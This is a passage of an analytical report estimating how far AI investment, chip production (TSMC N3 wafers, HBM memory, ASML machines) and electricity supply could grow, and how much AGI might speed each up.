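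The railways are a better comparison because private investors built them in the hope of profit. The ceiling they imply depends on whether it is measured against US or world GDP. At 4% of US GDP, it would be $1.3 trillion, which TrendForce expects the cloud providers to pass in 2027. Using world GDP raises it to $5.1 trillion, more than five times what the cloud providers spend now. World GDP seems the better choice because AI companies raise money and find customers in many countries, although political barriers between the United States and China keep the world from being a single market.

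Wartime figures are higher because governments can tax, ration and direct factories. Aschenbrenner notes that Britain and Japan each borrowed more than their GDP during the Second World War, and that China has invested over 40% of its GDP each year for two decades in peacetime. But China's investment paid for housing, roads and factories of every kind, and AI would have to displace much of this to get a comparable share of GDP.

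### What AI would have to earn

Companies will keep investing only if they expect to get their money back, so future revenue also implies a ceiling. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts four years and that investors require a return of 15% a year. Every dollar of equipment must then earn 40 cents a year after running costs, 25 to replace it and 15 for the investors. A company that spends a steady sum *I* each year ends up owning equipment worth 4*I*, which must earn

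0.40 × 4*I* = 1.6*I*.

To keep spending $957 billion a year, the cloud providers would eventually need to earn about $1.5 trillion a year from the equipment. They don't need that much yet, because most of the spending is recent. On the same assumptions, the five largest US investors will own about $1.4 trillion of equipment at the end of 2026, from which they must earn about $570 billion a year. Even if they only hold their spending at the 2026 level, the amount they must earn will roughly double.

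Aschenbrenner used Microsoft Office to illustrate how AI might bring in such sums. Office has about 350 million paid subscribers, and if a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI assistant, Microsoft would receive about $140 billion a year. Even if all of it were profit, that would support less than $90 billion of yearly investment. Subscriptions of this kind could pay for trillions of dollars of investment a year only if companies sold a great many of them. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the company's cloud business alone to reach $1 trillion in revenue within five to ten years. To bring in more than that, AI would have to take over a substantial part of the work that employers now pay people to do.

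Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, estimates how much investment that prize could justify. In the model, investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of work tasks. This raises output, and some of the additional output goes back into AI. An imaginary planner picks the path of investment that gives people the most valuable stream of consumption over time, taking into account that building very fast costs extra.

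With the standard settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that employers worldwide pay about $50 trillion a year for labour, so it would be worth spending a huge sum to speed the arrival of AI that could do all of that work. The five largest US investors actually spent $381 billion in 2025, about a 65th of what the planner would have invested.

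Potlogea and Ho tried to explain the gap by first assuming that AI developers capture only a small part of the benefits of their research, but this hardly changed modeled investment in 2025. They then made the planner uncertain, with a 50% chance that AI would never manage more than 30% of tasks. Investment fell to about 15% of world output, still far above actual investment. They suggest that investors may also fear regulation or special taxes, doubt that robots will become cheap, or copy other investors, but say they can't identify the main cause.

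Part of the answer is surely that no such planner exists. The planner can divert a quarter of the world's output from consumption by decree, while a company has to persuade lenders and shareholders who could put their money elsewhere. The standard settings also produce economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. GATE is more useful for estimating how large the gains from AI could be than how much money anyone could raise. But if investors came to expect full automation, investing 5% or 10% of world output would not be irrational.

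### What investors seem to expect

Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, using investment to infer how much more productive investors expect AI to become. The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was flat at about $150 billion in 2022 and 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024, $381 billion in 2025 and a forecast $755 billion in 2026. They estimate that it will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027, or 3.4% of US GDP.

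They assume that the companies owned $620 billion of AI equipment before the boom and that a quarter of it wears out every year. If AI becomes *m* times as productive, the companies want *m* times as much equipment. In the first year they replace what has worn out and buy the additional equipment, and in the next three years they replace a quarter of the enlarged stock each year. The total has to match the $2.45 trillion that the companies spend from 2024 to 2027:

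620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25*m*) = 2,452

This gives *m* ≈ 2.7. Unless the companies expect AI to become about 2.7 times as productive, they are investing at a loss.

The paper then assumes a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. It uses 50% because that expresses the greatest uncertainty, so the resulting probabilities are assumptions rather than findings. After 2030, the companies only need to replace old equipment.

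| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Yearly investment afterwards | Relative to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $441 billion | 0.6 |
| One | 50% | $1.19 trillion | 1.6 |
| Two | 25% | $3.19 trillion | 4.2 |

The top row matters for headroom because it shows that spending can already be above the level companies can sustain. Much of current investment enlarges the stock of equipment, which companies do only once for each jump in productivity. Without another jump, investment would fall by about 40% from its 2026 level, even though investors had been right about AI so far.

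The managers may also have been wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the calculation reveals what managers believe, and that managers overbuilt fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Competition could make overbuilding worse, since each company may be building for a share of the market that they can't all win. When the paper repeats the calculation for each company separately, the implied jump ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The paper derives expected productivity from spending, so it can't independently show that the spending is justified.

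Wachter and Wachter quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecasting that the industry will spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". Spending growth no longer has to accelerate to reach that level. If the cloud providers spend $1.5 trillion in 2027, growth of a third would bring them to $2 trillion in 2028, about 1.4% of world output. In 2024 Aschenbrenner forecast AI investment of $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Actual spending in 2026 is nearly twice his figure, but it includes spending on things other than AI, which he didn't count.

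### Headroom under three ceilings

The methods give ceilings from about 1% of world output, if investors copy the British railway boom on the scale of the US economy, to the 24% of GATE's planner. The table below works out the headroom for 2%, 5% and 10%. The number of years left is

*n* = ln *H* / ln(*g* / *e*),

where *H* is the headroom, *g* is the yearly growth factor of spending and *e* is that of world output. The ceiling rises with output, which the IMF expects to grow about 4.6% a year in dollar terms until 2031, so *e* is 1.046. The table uses TrendForce's growth factors of 2.06 for 2026 and 1.6 for 2027. The last column gives the earnings needed to sustain spending at the ceiling, as a share of the $50 trillion that employers pay for labour.

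| Ceiling (share of world GDP) | Yearly spending | Headroom over $957 billion | Years left at 1.6-fold growth | Years left at 2.06-fold growth | Required earnings (share of world wages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.6 trillion | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 8% |
| 5% | $6.4 trillion | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 20% |
| 10% | $12.8 trillion | 13.4 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 41% |

If spending grows 1.6-fold a year, it reaches the three ceilings in late 2028, at the end of 2030 and in mid-2032. The highest ceiling is about five times the lowest, but spending reaches it less than four years later. If AGI arrives in 2027, when the cloud providers are spending $1.5 trillion, the ratios of ceiling to spending will already have fallen to 1.8, 4.5 and 8.9.

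A ceiling of 2% seems attainable without AGI. It is half the railway rate, and Amodei's forecast implies most of that spending. For 5%, AI would have to earn as much as a fifth of the world's wages, which is hard to imagine unless it can already do a large part of office work. Spending 10% would mean investing more than twice as much in AI as the roughly $5.5 trillion a year that US companies and households now invest in everything. That would probably take AGI, a government acting as if it were at war, or both.

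### Signs of strain in late 2026

The four largest US investors in AI have little spare cash left. Their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion for the twelve months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, about $270 billion more than in 2026. Their current free cash flow would cover less than a quarter of that increase, and the rest would have to come from higher earnings, loans or new shares.

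Some of the money already comes from outside the companies. Wachter and Wachter report that Oracle set up a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 to pay for its next year of building. Other companies rent data centres instead of paying for them up front. Microsoft's commitments under leases that had not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Meta owns only 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they are built.

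Shareholders also have to accept these plans, and promises of growth may not persuade them. Fitzgerald notes that Amazon's third-quarter results disappointed Wall Street, even though Jassy raised the prospect of $1 trillion in revenue.

This shows that the four companies are near the most they can pay for out of their own earnings, roughly $800 billion a year, and that outsiders will increasingly decide how much more they spend. It doesn't show that spending has reached its ceiling. In October, the companies were all still signaling that spending would rise. Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Google would find it hard to cut spending quickly because it has committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

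### How far AGI would raise the ceiling, and how fast

AGI could raise the ceiling by making the economy grow faster, but this would take time. Without assuming AGI, the IMF expects world output to rise by 25% between 2026 and 2031. When Potlogea and Ho ran GATE with all its optional obstacles to growth, the simulated world economy grew 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. Five years of such growth would raise the ceiling by 76%, but spending that grows 1.6-fold a year would rise by that much in about fourteen months.

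The share of output that investors are willing to commit could change much more. Half of the uncertainty in GATE's more cautious version concerns whether AI can ever do most work, and a working AGI would settle that for cognitive work. One can estimate the effect from figures in Wachter and Wachter, who interpret Amodei's vision of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion a year altogether. That is 22 times what they expect the AI sector to produce in 2027. In their model, equipment grows in proportion to output, so the companies would want about $37 trillion of it and would spend $9 trillion a year on replacements. That spending is about 7% of world output in 2026 and almost ten times what the cloud providers spend now.

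The estimate is probably too high for the first years. It values every additional worker at the current average, although 300 million new workers would drive down the price of the work they do. AI companies would also have to find customers, and businesses take time to reorganise. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any new products AGI might create.

Financing would probably take years rather than months to adjust. Wachter and Wachter assume that from 2029 companies close a third of the gap between the equipment they have and the equipment they want each year, which leaves 30% of the gap after three years. They chose this pace for simplicity, after finding that the standard economic formula didn't fit the recent acceleration. Cotra had noted that a few executives could redirect tens of billions of dollars in cash very quickly. But the companies now spend almost all the cash they generate,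 so an AGI developer would depend more on outside investors and lenders, who would first have to agree that AGI had arrived and that its owners would be allowed to keep the profits. Once they agreed, the share prices of the companies that owned the AGI would rise, and those companies could borrow far more against their higher value.

Berg and Ho estimate that a US government programme with Apollo's peak share of GDP would have $244 billion a year, only a quarter of what the cloud providers already spend. It would have a larger effect by reallocating existing resources. The government could pool private companies' chips, which would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, and it could speed up the power supply by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. To raise the ceiling on AI spending, governments would have to borrow as they do in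 wartime. They might instead lower it by taxing AI profits or through the stricter permitting rules that the Carnegie Endowment already sees in the United States.

Extra spending would take time to increase computing power, even if the money were available immediately. Epoch AI estimates a lead time of two to three years for very large data centres and their power plants, which cost $10–30 billion each. Until they are ready, much of the extra money would only push up chip prices.

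## How fast chip production can expand

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the compute in newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles about every nine months. The sixfold growth of 2023 came from a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, in the quarter that ended in July.

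Chip factories have grown much more slowly. TSMC's total capacity has historically risen by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, as the Korean journalist 박 reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (2026). If capacity grows 7% a year and each square millimetre of chip becomes 1.35 times as fast (the estimate of the commenter who disagreed with Nesov), compute grows only 1.44-fold a year. For AI compute to grow 2.5-fold, AI's share of capacity must also grow about 1.7-fold. The industry association SEMI projects faster growth for the most advanced lines, 14% a year, but AI's share would still have to grow 1.6-fold. More than half of the growth in AI chips has therefore probably come from shifting capacity to AI from other uses. Once no more can be shifted, AI compute would, by the same calculation, double every 19 to 23 months instead of every nine.

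### From an order to a finished chip

Suppose a cloud company orders 100,000 more Rubin chips than it had planned to buy. TSMC must first make the processors on silicon discs called wafers, each of which holds many chips. It uses a process called N3, which until recently was used mostly for phone and PC processors. Chiam, Xie and Wang report in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026) that all the main families of AI chips are moving to N3 in 2026. Their figures imply about six Rubins per wafer, so the order needs around 16,000 wafers.

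TSMC has no wafers to spare. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to shift some steps to other fabs. It can't add machines because it has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free space they stand in. A wafer takes months to pass through a working line, but a new fab takes two to three years to build, according to TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

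A new fab also needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and they cost about $300 million each. An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States says the wait for one is 12 to 18 months. ASML almost certainly makes about 65 a year. The engineer gives that figure in one place and 65 a quarter in another, but the quarterly rate would mean 260 machines a year, costing $78 billion, which is more than TSMC plans to invest in total in 2026.

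The supply of machines is also tight. According to *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026), Wei said in June that TSMC was short of equipment because its suppliers were short of components. But Wendell Huang, the finance chief, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he foresaw no bottlenecks because TSMC plans with its suppliers well in advance. Both can be right, since TSMC has probably secured the machines for the fabs it has planned but would have to wait for ASML if it suddenly decided to build twice as many. An analyst on the call said ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity, but for 2028.

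Each Rubin also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. HBM is a kind of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, but it uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. TrendForce estimates that HBM and server memory modules together account for 51% of the DRAM supply in 2026. TrendForce (2026) expects the supply of HBM and other server memory to grow 27% in 2027, partly because new fabs will start up in the second half of the year. That may not be enough, because each new AI chip needs more memory than the last. Rubin has 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell chips. If HBM supply grew by 27% and every chip needed 50% more, there would be enough for 15% fewer chips, though each would be faster.

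In the last step, a packaging plant joins the processor and memory on a common base. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that packaging was becoming less of a constraint, but in July Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. Packaging should still be the easiest limit to relieve, because other companies can do the work. TSMC's customers have already used the subcontractor Amkor, and some are adopting a packaging method from Intel. Wei welcomed Intel's method because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

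As of late 2026, the supply of N3 wafers probably limits AI chip production more than anything else. Wei said in January that the cloud companies, which buy from TSMC's customers, had told him to fix the shortage of TSMC's silicon before worrying about any other. Advanced chip production still fell short of demand on 23 November, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026).

Memory and wafers are almost equally scarce, so a chip designer who obtained extra wafers would soon need extra HBM. Memory prices have risen far more than wafer prices, partly because the two industries handle shortages differently. Memory makers charge what buyers will pay, and one of them has a gross margin of 86%. TSMC prefers to keep its prices fairly stable and choose who gets the wafers.

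### How much phones and PCs can still give up

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026, including those for the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI data centres. They expect that share to reach 86% in 2027, even though TSMC is adding capacity. If AI took every N3 wafer, AI's supply of them would therefore rise by about two thirds in 2026, but only by a sixth in 2027. Most of the room that the commenter under Nesov's post saw on N3 in 2025 has gone, partly because AI chips that TSMC used to make on older lines have moved to N3.

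N3 brings in only about a third of TSMC's wafer revenue, so AI's share of all advanced wafers may be lower than its share of N3. TSMC is also converting machines from its older N5 lines to N3, but this takes some capacity away from existing AI chips, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of N5.

Chiam and colleagues calculated what AI would gain from the 437,000 N3 wafers that phone makers were due to use in 2026.

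| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Additional Rubin chips | Or additional TPU v7 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

Even the larger transfer, of 109,000 wafers, would increase AI's supply of N3 wafers by at most 17%. Phones use at most 40% of N3 wafers, so AI must already use at least 650,000. Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The additional 1.5 million processors would equal less than six months of shipments at that rate. But the lines are already running, so the first additional processors could leave them within months.

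The processors would still need memory. If consumer device makers cut shipments by 25%, they would free DRAM equal to about 7% of total demand and nearly 80% of the demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. But memory makers who converted that capacity could produce only about 27% more HBM, because HBM takes three times the wafer capacity per bit. They also now have less reason to convert, since ordinary DRAM has become about as profitable as HBM. Chiam and colleagues expected a smaller cut, of 10–15%, and thought memory makers had already planned for it.

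High prices are already moving some capacity to AI. Higher memory prices make phones more expensive, so people buy fewer of them and phone makers need fewer wafers. In *Rising Costs Threaten Notebook Demand in 2027, Raising Risks of Shipment Declines* (2026), TrendForce forecasts that notebook shipments will fall by a low single-digit percentage in 2027, with rising costs replacing shortages as the main risk. A decline that small won't free much capacity for AI.

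Each generation of chips may give AI a new source of capacity. Phone makers are moving to N2, the process after N3, and TSMC expects its N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. When AI chips move to N2, they can take capacity from phones again. Capacity on a given set of lines can be reallocated only once, but phone sales keep helping to fund new lines that AI can later take over.

### TSMC's building programme

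In July, TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, about 50% more than it spent in 2025. TSMC said on its October call that nearly 20 fabs were under construction (transcript in 张, *台积电法说会*). Over the next several years, it plans to build 13 advanced chip and packaging fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad. It normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but it has made an exception for N3.

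| New N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further fab | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

Output grows gradually after each of these dates. Wei said in January that TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, and that it was meant for 2028 and 2029. An entirely new process takes even longer. TSMC says it needs five to seven years to develop one, build the capacity and reach high volume.

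TSMC doesn't expect to catch up with demand soon. In January Wei hoped that the gap would narrow in 2028 or 2029, and in July he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030. In October TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. However, Wei also said he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders as fast as TSMC expanded (郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). As a seller, TSMC has a reason to describe demand as strong, and it repeated the message in November at a government meeting meant to maintain confidence in Taiwan's economy. But it is also risking tens of billions of dollars of its own money on the forecast.

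The present shortage goes back to decisions TSMC made several years ago. Stratechery points out that TSMC's investment fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as the cloud companies began buying heavily. It then rose 37% in 2025. TSMC's caution is rational, because nearly all of a chipmaker's costs go into building the fab, and those costs remain if the orders disappear. Wei said that overbuilding would be a "big disaster". He also discounts customers' forecasts, since each may be sincere but together they add up to more than the industry can use. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres itself. In October it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its investment budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

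Stratechery argues that only competition would make TSMC take more risk, because it would then lose business to a rival if it built too little. Samsung and Intel are the obvious rivals, and Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have started a chipmaking project called Terafab. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says competitors have no shortcut, since a chip designer needs about five years to adopt a new manufacturer's process, test it and reach volume production. At that pace, a project that began in 2026 would reach volume production in about 2031.

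By October TSMC was in talks with Terafab about using its capacity. The two had not agreed on how to cooperate, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run the fab. If it did, Terafab could use processes that already work, and the delay might be closer to the two to three years an ordinary new fab takes. Musk would be providing money and a building, which TSMC could have arranged itself, and taking on some of the risk that makes TSMC cautious. The talks might therefore lead to more capacity than TSMC would have built alone, but they would not create the independent competitor that Stratechery wants.

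### Why money raises prices before output

In October 2026 TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 growth in the nine largest cloud providers' capital spending from 50% to 60%. The extra ten percentage points amount to about $96 billion on the 2026 total of $957 billion. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) gives the firm's three reasons, none of which involves making more chips. TrendForce expects complete systems to cost more, component shortages are pushing up suppliers' quotes, and some suppliers want payment in advance to guarantee delivery, so the cloud providers must pay sooner.

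Memory prices have risen especially fast. Contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce put the further increase at about 270%, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). It also forecast in August that memory would take up 68% of cloud providers' investment in 2027, up from 47% in 2026. At 50% growth, every $100 that they invest in 2026 becomes $150 in 2027, so their spending on memory grows by a factor of

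(0.68 × 150) / (0.47 × 100) ≈ 2.2.

If they get 27% more memory for that money, the price per bit rises by about 70%. The amount left for everything else falls from $53 to $48.

The 68% is probably too high. 68% of TrendForce's October total of $1.5 trillion is just over $1 trillion, about as much as the firm expects all the world's servers, including their processors, to be worth in 2027. The calculation also includes flash storage, for which the 27% may not hold. But even if memory took a much smaller share, a large part of the growth in investment would go to memory makers as profit.

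This matters for spending headroom because the ceilings in the previous section are in dollars, and a rapid rise in spending would not buy proportionally more chips. If AGI arrived and investors quickly raised spending to 2.7 times its present level, but chip supply grew by only 27% in the first year, the average chip price would more than double.

Higher prices eventually increase supply. Chipmakers can shift capacity from phones and PCs to AI chips within months, and higher prices give them the money and incentive to build new fabs. Advance payments also help by reducing the manufacturer's risk. But new fabs still take two to three years, so an AGI developer with unlimited funds would at first be bidding against other AI companies for roughly the same supply of chips.

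### A Samsung engineer's estimate of what AGI would add

All these lead times assume human engineers and managers. The Samsung engineer concluded that chip production would hardly accelerate even if AI could suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The growth rate of leading-edge capacity (7 nanometres and below) would rise by 20–30%, from the 14% a year that SEMI projects to 16.8–18.2%. After three years, the industry would have at most 11% more capacity than it would without such AI.

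The engineer accepts that AGI could greatly speed up fab planning, defect analysis and technician training. But three obstacles would remain.

Equipment is one limit on how fast chip production can expand. ASML, which makes EUV lithography machines, depends on specialised suppliers that grind optics and build components to extreme precision, and these suppliers would have to expand before ASML could. Assembling an EUV machine and setting it up in a fab takes seven to nine months.

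Yield, the percentage of chips that work, also limits how fast production can expand. A wafer goes through thousands of steps that affect one another, so a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Simulations can't yet predict all of these interactions, so engineers have to run real wafers, study the failures, adjust the process and run more. One run can take months, and raising the yield of a new process has usually taken one to two years. AGI would make the analysis between runs almost instant but wouldn't shorten the runs.

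The third obstacle is physical waiting time. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength. Some faults in new equipment appear only after it has run for weeks or months.

According to the engineer, robots would add little because machines already do nearly everything inside an advanced fab except maintenance and repair. Technicians are scarce, but their basic training takes only eight to ten weeks. If a general-purpose robot fitted the wrong seal to a $300 million machine, the damage would outweigh the value of several months of its work.

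The obstacles are real, but the 20–30% figure doesn't follow from them. The engineer calls it a guess based on experience and doesn't calculate how much time each step would save. It also covers only the next two to three years, when most new capacity will come from fabs already under construction. AGI can do little about those, whatever it may achieve later. The argument also depends on which figure for ASML's output is correct. It holds if ASML made 65 machines a year, but at 65 a quarter, equipment would be a much weaker limit than the argument needs. The engineer says that an increase to more than 200 machines a year within two years would show that the obstacles were mainly organisational.

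Better yield could also give a larger immediate gain than the estimate allows. In one of the engineer's examples, 70% of chips work, so perfect yield would produce 43% more working chips from the same wafers. That is far more than the 11% difference after three years, though the gain could happen only once and no manufacturer reaches perfect yield.

The estimate's biggest omission is better chip designs, since it covers only chip area. Chip design is digital office work, which the engineer assumes AGI can do at ten times human speed. Progress would speed up by less than that because new designs must still go through the fab for testing, but existing production lines can make them without new buildings. Counting arithmetic operations may also understate the gains from better designs. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew only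 2.6-fold.

### Could AI-directed workers and robots build fabs faster?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect far more from AI in the physical economy. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes three stages of growth after AI takes over cognitive work. At first, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year with present-day physical technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

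Davidson and Hadshar disagree with the Samsung engineer partly because they consider the whole economy, in which many workers lack expert guidance and many firms are far less efficient than the best. An advanced fab already has experts and automated machines, so AI can improve it less. AI-directed labour would help more outside the fab, for example in building its shell or in the hundreds of firms that make parts for ASML, which is also where the engineer expects the delays. AI might double the output of an optics supplier in two years instead of five, but it couldn't do so in the few months that a very fast takeoff would leave.

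The growth in compute is the growth in chip area multiplied by the improvement in chips. The table assumes that AI's share of chip production stays constant. "Twice the pace" means designers make two years of the usual progress in one year.

| Assumption | Growth in chip area per year | Improvement in chips per year | Growth in compute per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.54 | 19 months |
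| The engineer's highest estimate | 1.18 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 18 months |
| The same, with design at twice the pace | 1.18 | 1.82 | 2.15 | 11 months |
| Tenfold chip area in five years, design at twice the pace | 1.58 | 1.82 | 2.9 | 8 months |

Even if fabs grew tenfold in five years and design progressed at twice its usual pace, new compute would grow only slightly faster than it does now. AI companies reached the present rate without AGI because they could take capacity from others. Better design makes a larger difference than the engineer's extra fab growth, and it would probably also arrive sooner.

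Wartime production is the usual evidence that industry can grow quickly when a government demands it. American factories built about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and about 96,000 in 1944, which is growth of 1.7-fold a year. This is well above the Samsung engineer's 1.18-fold and close to the pace of a tenfold increase in five years. The factories relied on human managers and mostly existing technology, which suggests that the engineer's limits would loosen with more time and enough money.

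But new factories took time even then. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and didn't reach its peak rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944. Much of the faster growth came from converting existing plants after the government stopped civilian car production in early 1942. Many carmakers could learn to make aircraft parts, whereas no other company can make ASML's machines. Today's nearest equivalent to the car plants is the chip capacity that serves phones and PCs, but little of that capacity will be left to convert on N3 if AGI arrives after 2027.

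## Electricity and data centres

AI chips need a building, cooling and electricity, and researchers disagree about whether these will be harder to get than the chips themselves. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing capacity. Berg and Ho concluded that a national AI project could get enough power for even a very large training run, and that chips would run short first, at least for a while.

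### From chips to gigawatts

An Nvidia H100 can draw 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling also need power, so Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to estimate the whole site's power needs per chip, which gives 1.75 kilowatts for an H100. Other computing equipment uses much of the extra power. Cooling and similar losses add 20–40% to the IT power, which is the power used by the chips and all the other computing equipment.

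Newer chips draw more power but do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the last two buildings at OpenAI's Abilene site added 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips, 206 megawatts of IT power and the compute of 255,000 H100s. Each B300, with its share of the server and network, therefore draws about 2 kilowatts and provides as much compute as about 2.5 H100s.

Operations per watt have improved by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The recent gain looks smaller when compute is measured in H100-equivalents, as it is here. A B300 has two and a half times the compute of an H100, but the chip alone is rated at 1,400 watts, twice as much as an H100, so operations per watt rose by only a quarter over about three years. The gain is larger for less precise arithmetic, which H100-equivalents don't count. Assuming 40% a year may therefore be optimistic.

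### How much power AI uses now

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres that can draw a total of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. In September 2026 it tracked 86, which it estimated held 44% of the world's AI compute (*AI data centers*). If the 99 hold about half, AI data centres worldwide can draw roughly 40 gigawatts. They typically use 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so they draw about 28 gigawatts on average.

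The largest site in September was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts its IT power at 946 megawatts. By early November, a site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). By the end of November, Colossus 2 was ahead again with 1,246 megawatts.

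Forecasts of AI's electricity use differ widely. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) projects that American AI data centres will reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the present trend continues. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts that the electricity consumption of AI-focused data centres will only triple by 2030. The agency's forecast looks too low, because perhaps 60–80% of the AI chips sold were running at the end of 2025, which would have required 18–24 gigawatts, so capacity has already about doubled in one year.

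### What a tenfold increase would need

Suppose installed AI compute grows tenfold in two years, somewhat faster than the recent 2.6-fold a year. If efficiency doesn't improve, capacity has to rise from 40 to 400 gigawatts. If operations per watt improve by 40% a year, they nearly double in two years, and the requirement falls to

400 / 1.4² ≈ 204 gigawatts.

American power plants generate about 500 gigawatts on average. The world uses about 3,200 gigawatts, calculated from the Brookings figure that 415 terawatt-hours were 1.5% of world consumption in 2024. The table assumes that data centres use 70% of their capacity.

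| Case | Capacity | Average consumption | Compared with US generation | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 40 GW | 28 GW | 6% | 0.9% |
| Tenfold compute, no efficiency gain | 400 GW | 280 GW | 56% | 9% |
| Tenfold compute, 40% a year gain | 204 GW | 143 GW | 29% | 4.5% |

According to the IEA, world electricity demand grew 3% in 2025, which is about 95 gigawatts of average power. Assuming efficiency improves, AI would need 115 gigawatts more in two years, or 60% of the world's usual growth over that time. The world could probably supply this, but the United States could hardly do it alone.

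### Where new power could come from

Grid power is usually the cheapest and most reliable, but connecting to the grid takes years. Companies typically ask to have power within two years. American power projects that started up in 2025 took a median of five years to go from connection request to commercial operation, according to Fortune (2026).

Much of the wait is for studies. Before connecting anything large, the grid operator simulates the hours of peak demand and works out which lines and substations need upgrading. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) attributes the delays to the rule that operators handle requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for them. Developers therefore file speculative requests, and when they withdraw one, the operator may have to redo the studies for projects behind it. At the end of 2025, power plants and batteries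 with a capacity of over 2,060 gigawatts were waiting to connect, about twice the capacity of the existing American fleet. Quartz (2026) reports that only 13% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2019 had been built by the end of 2024.

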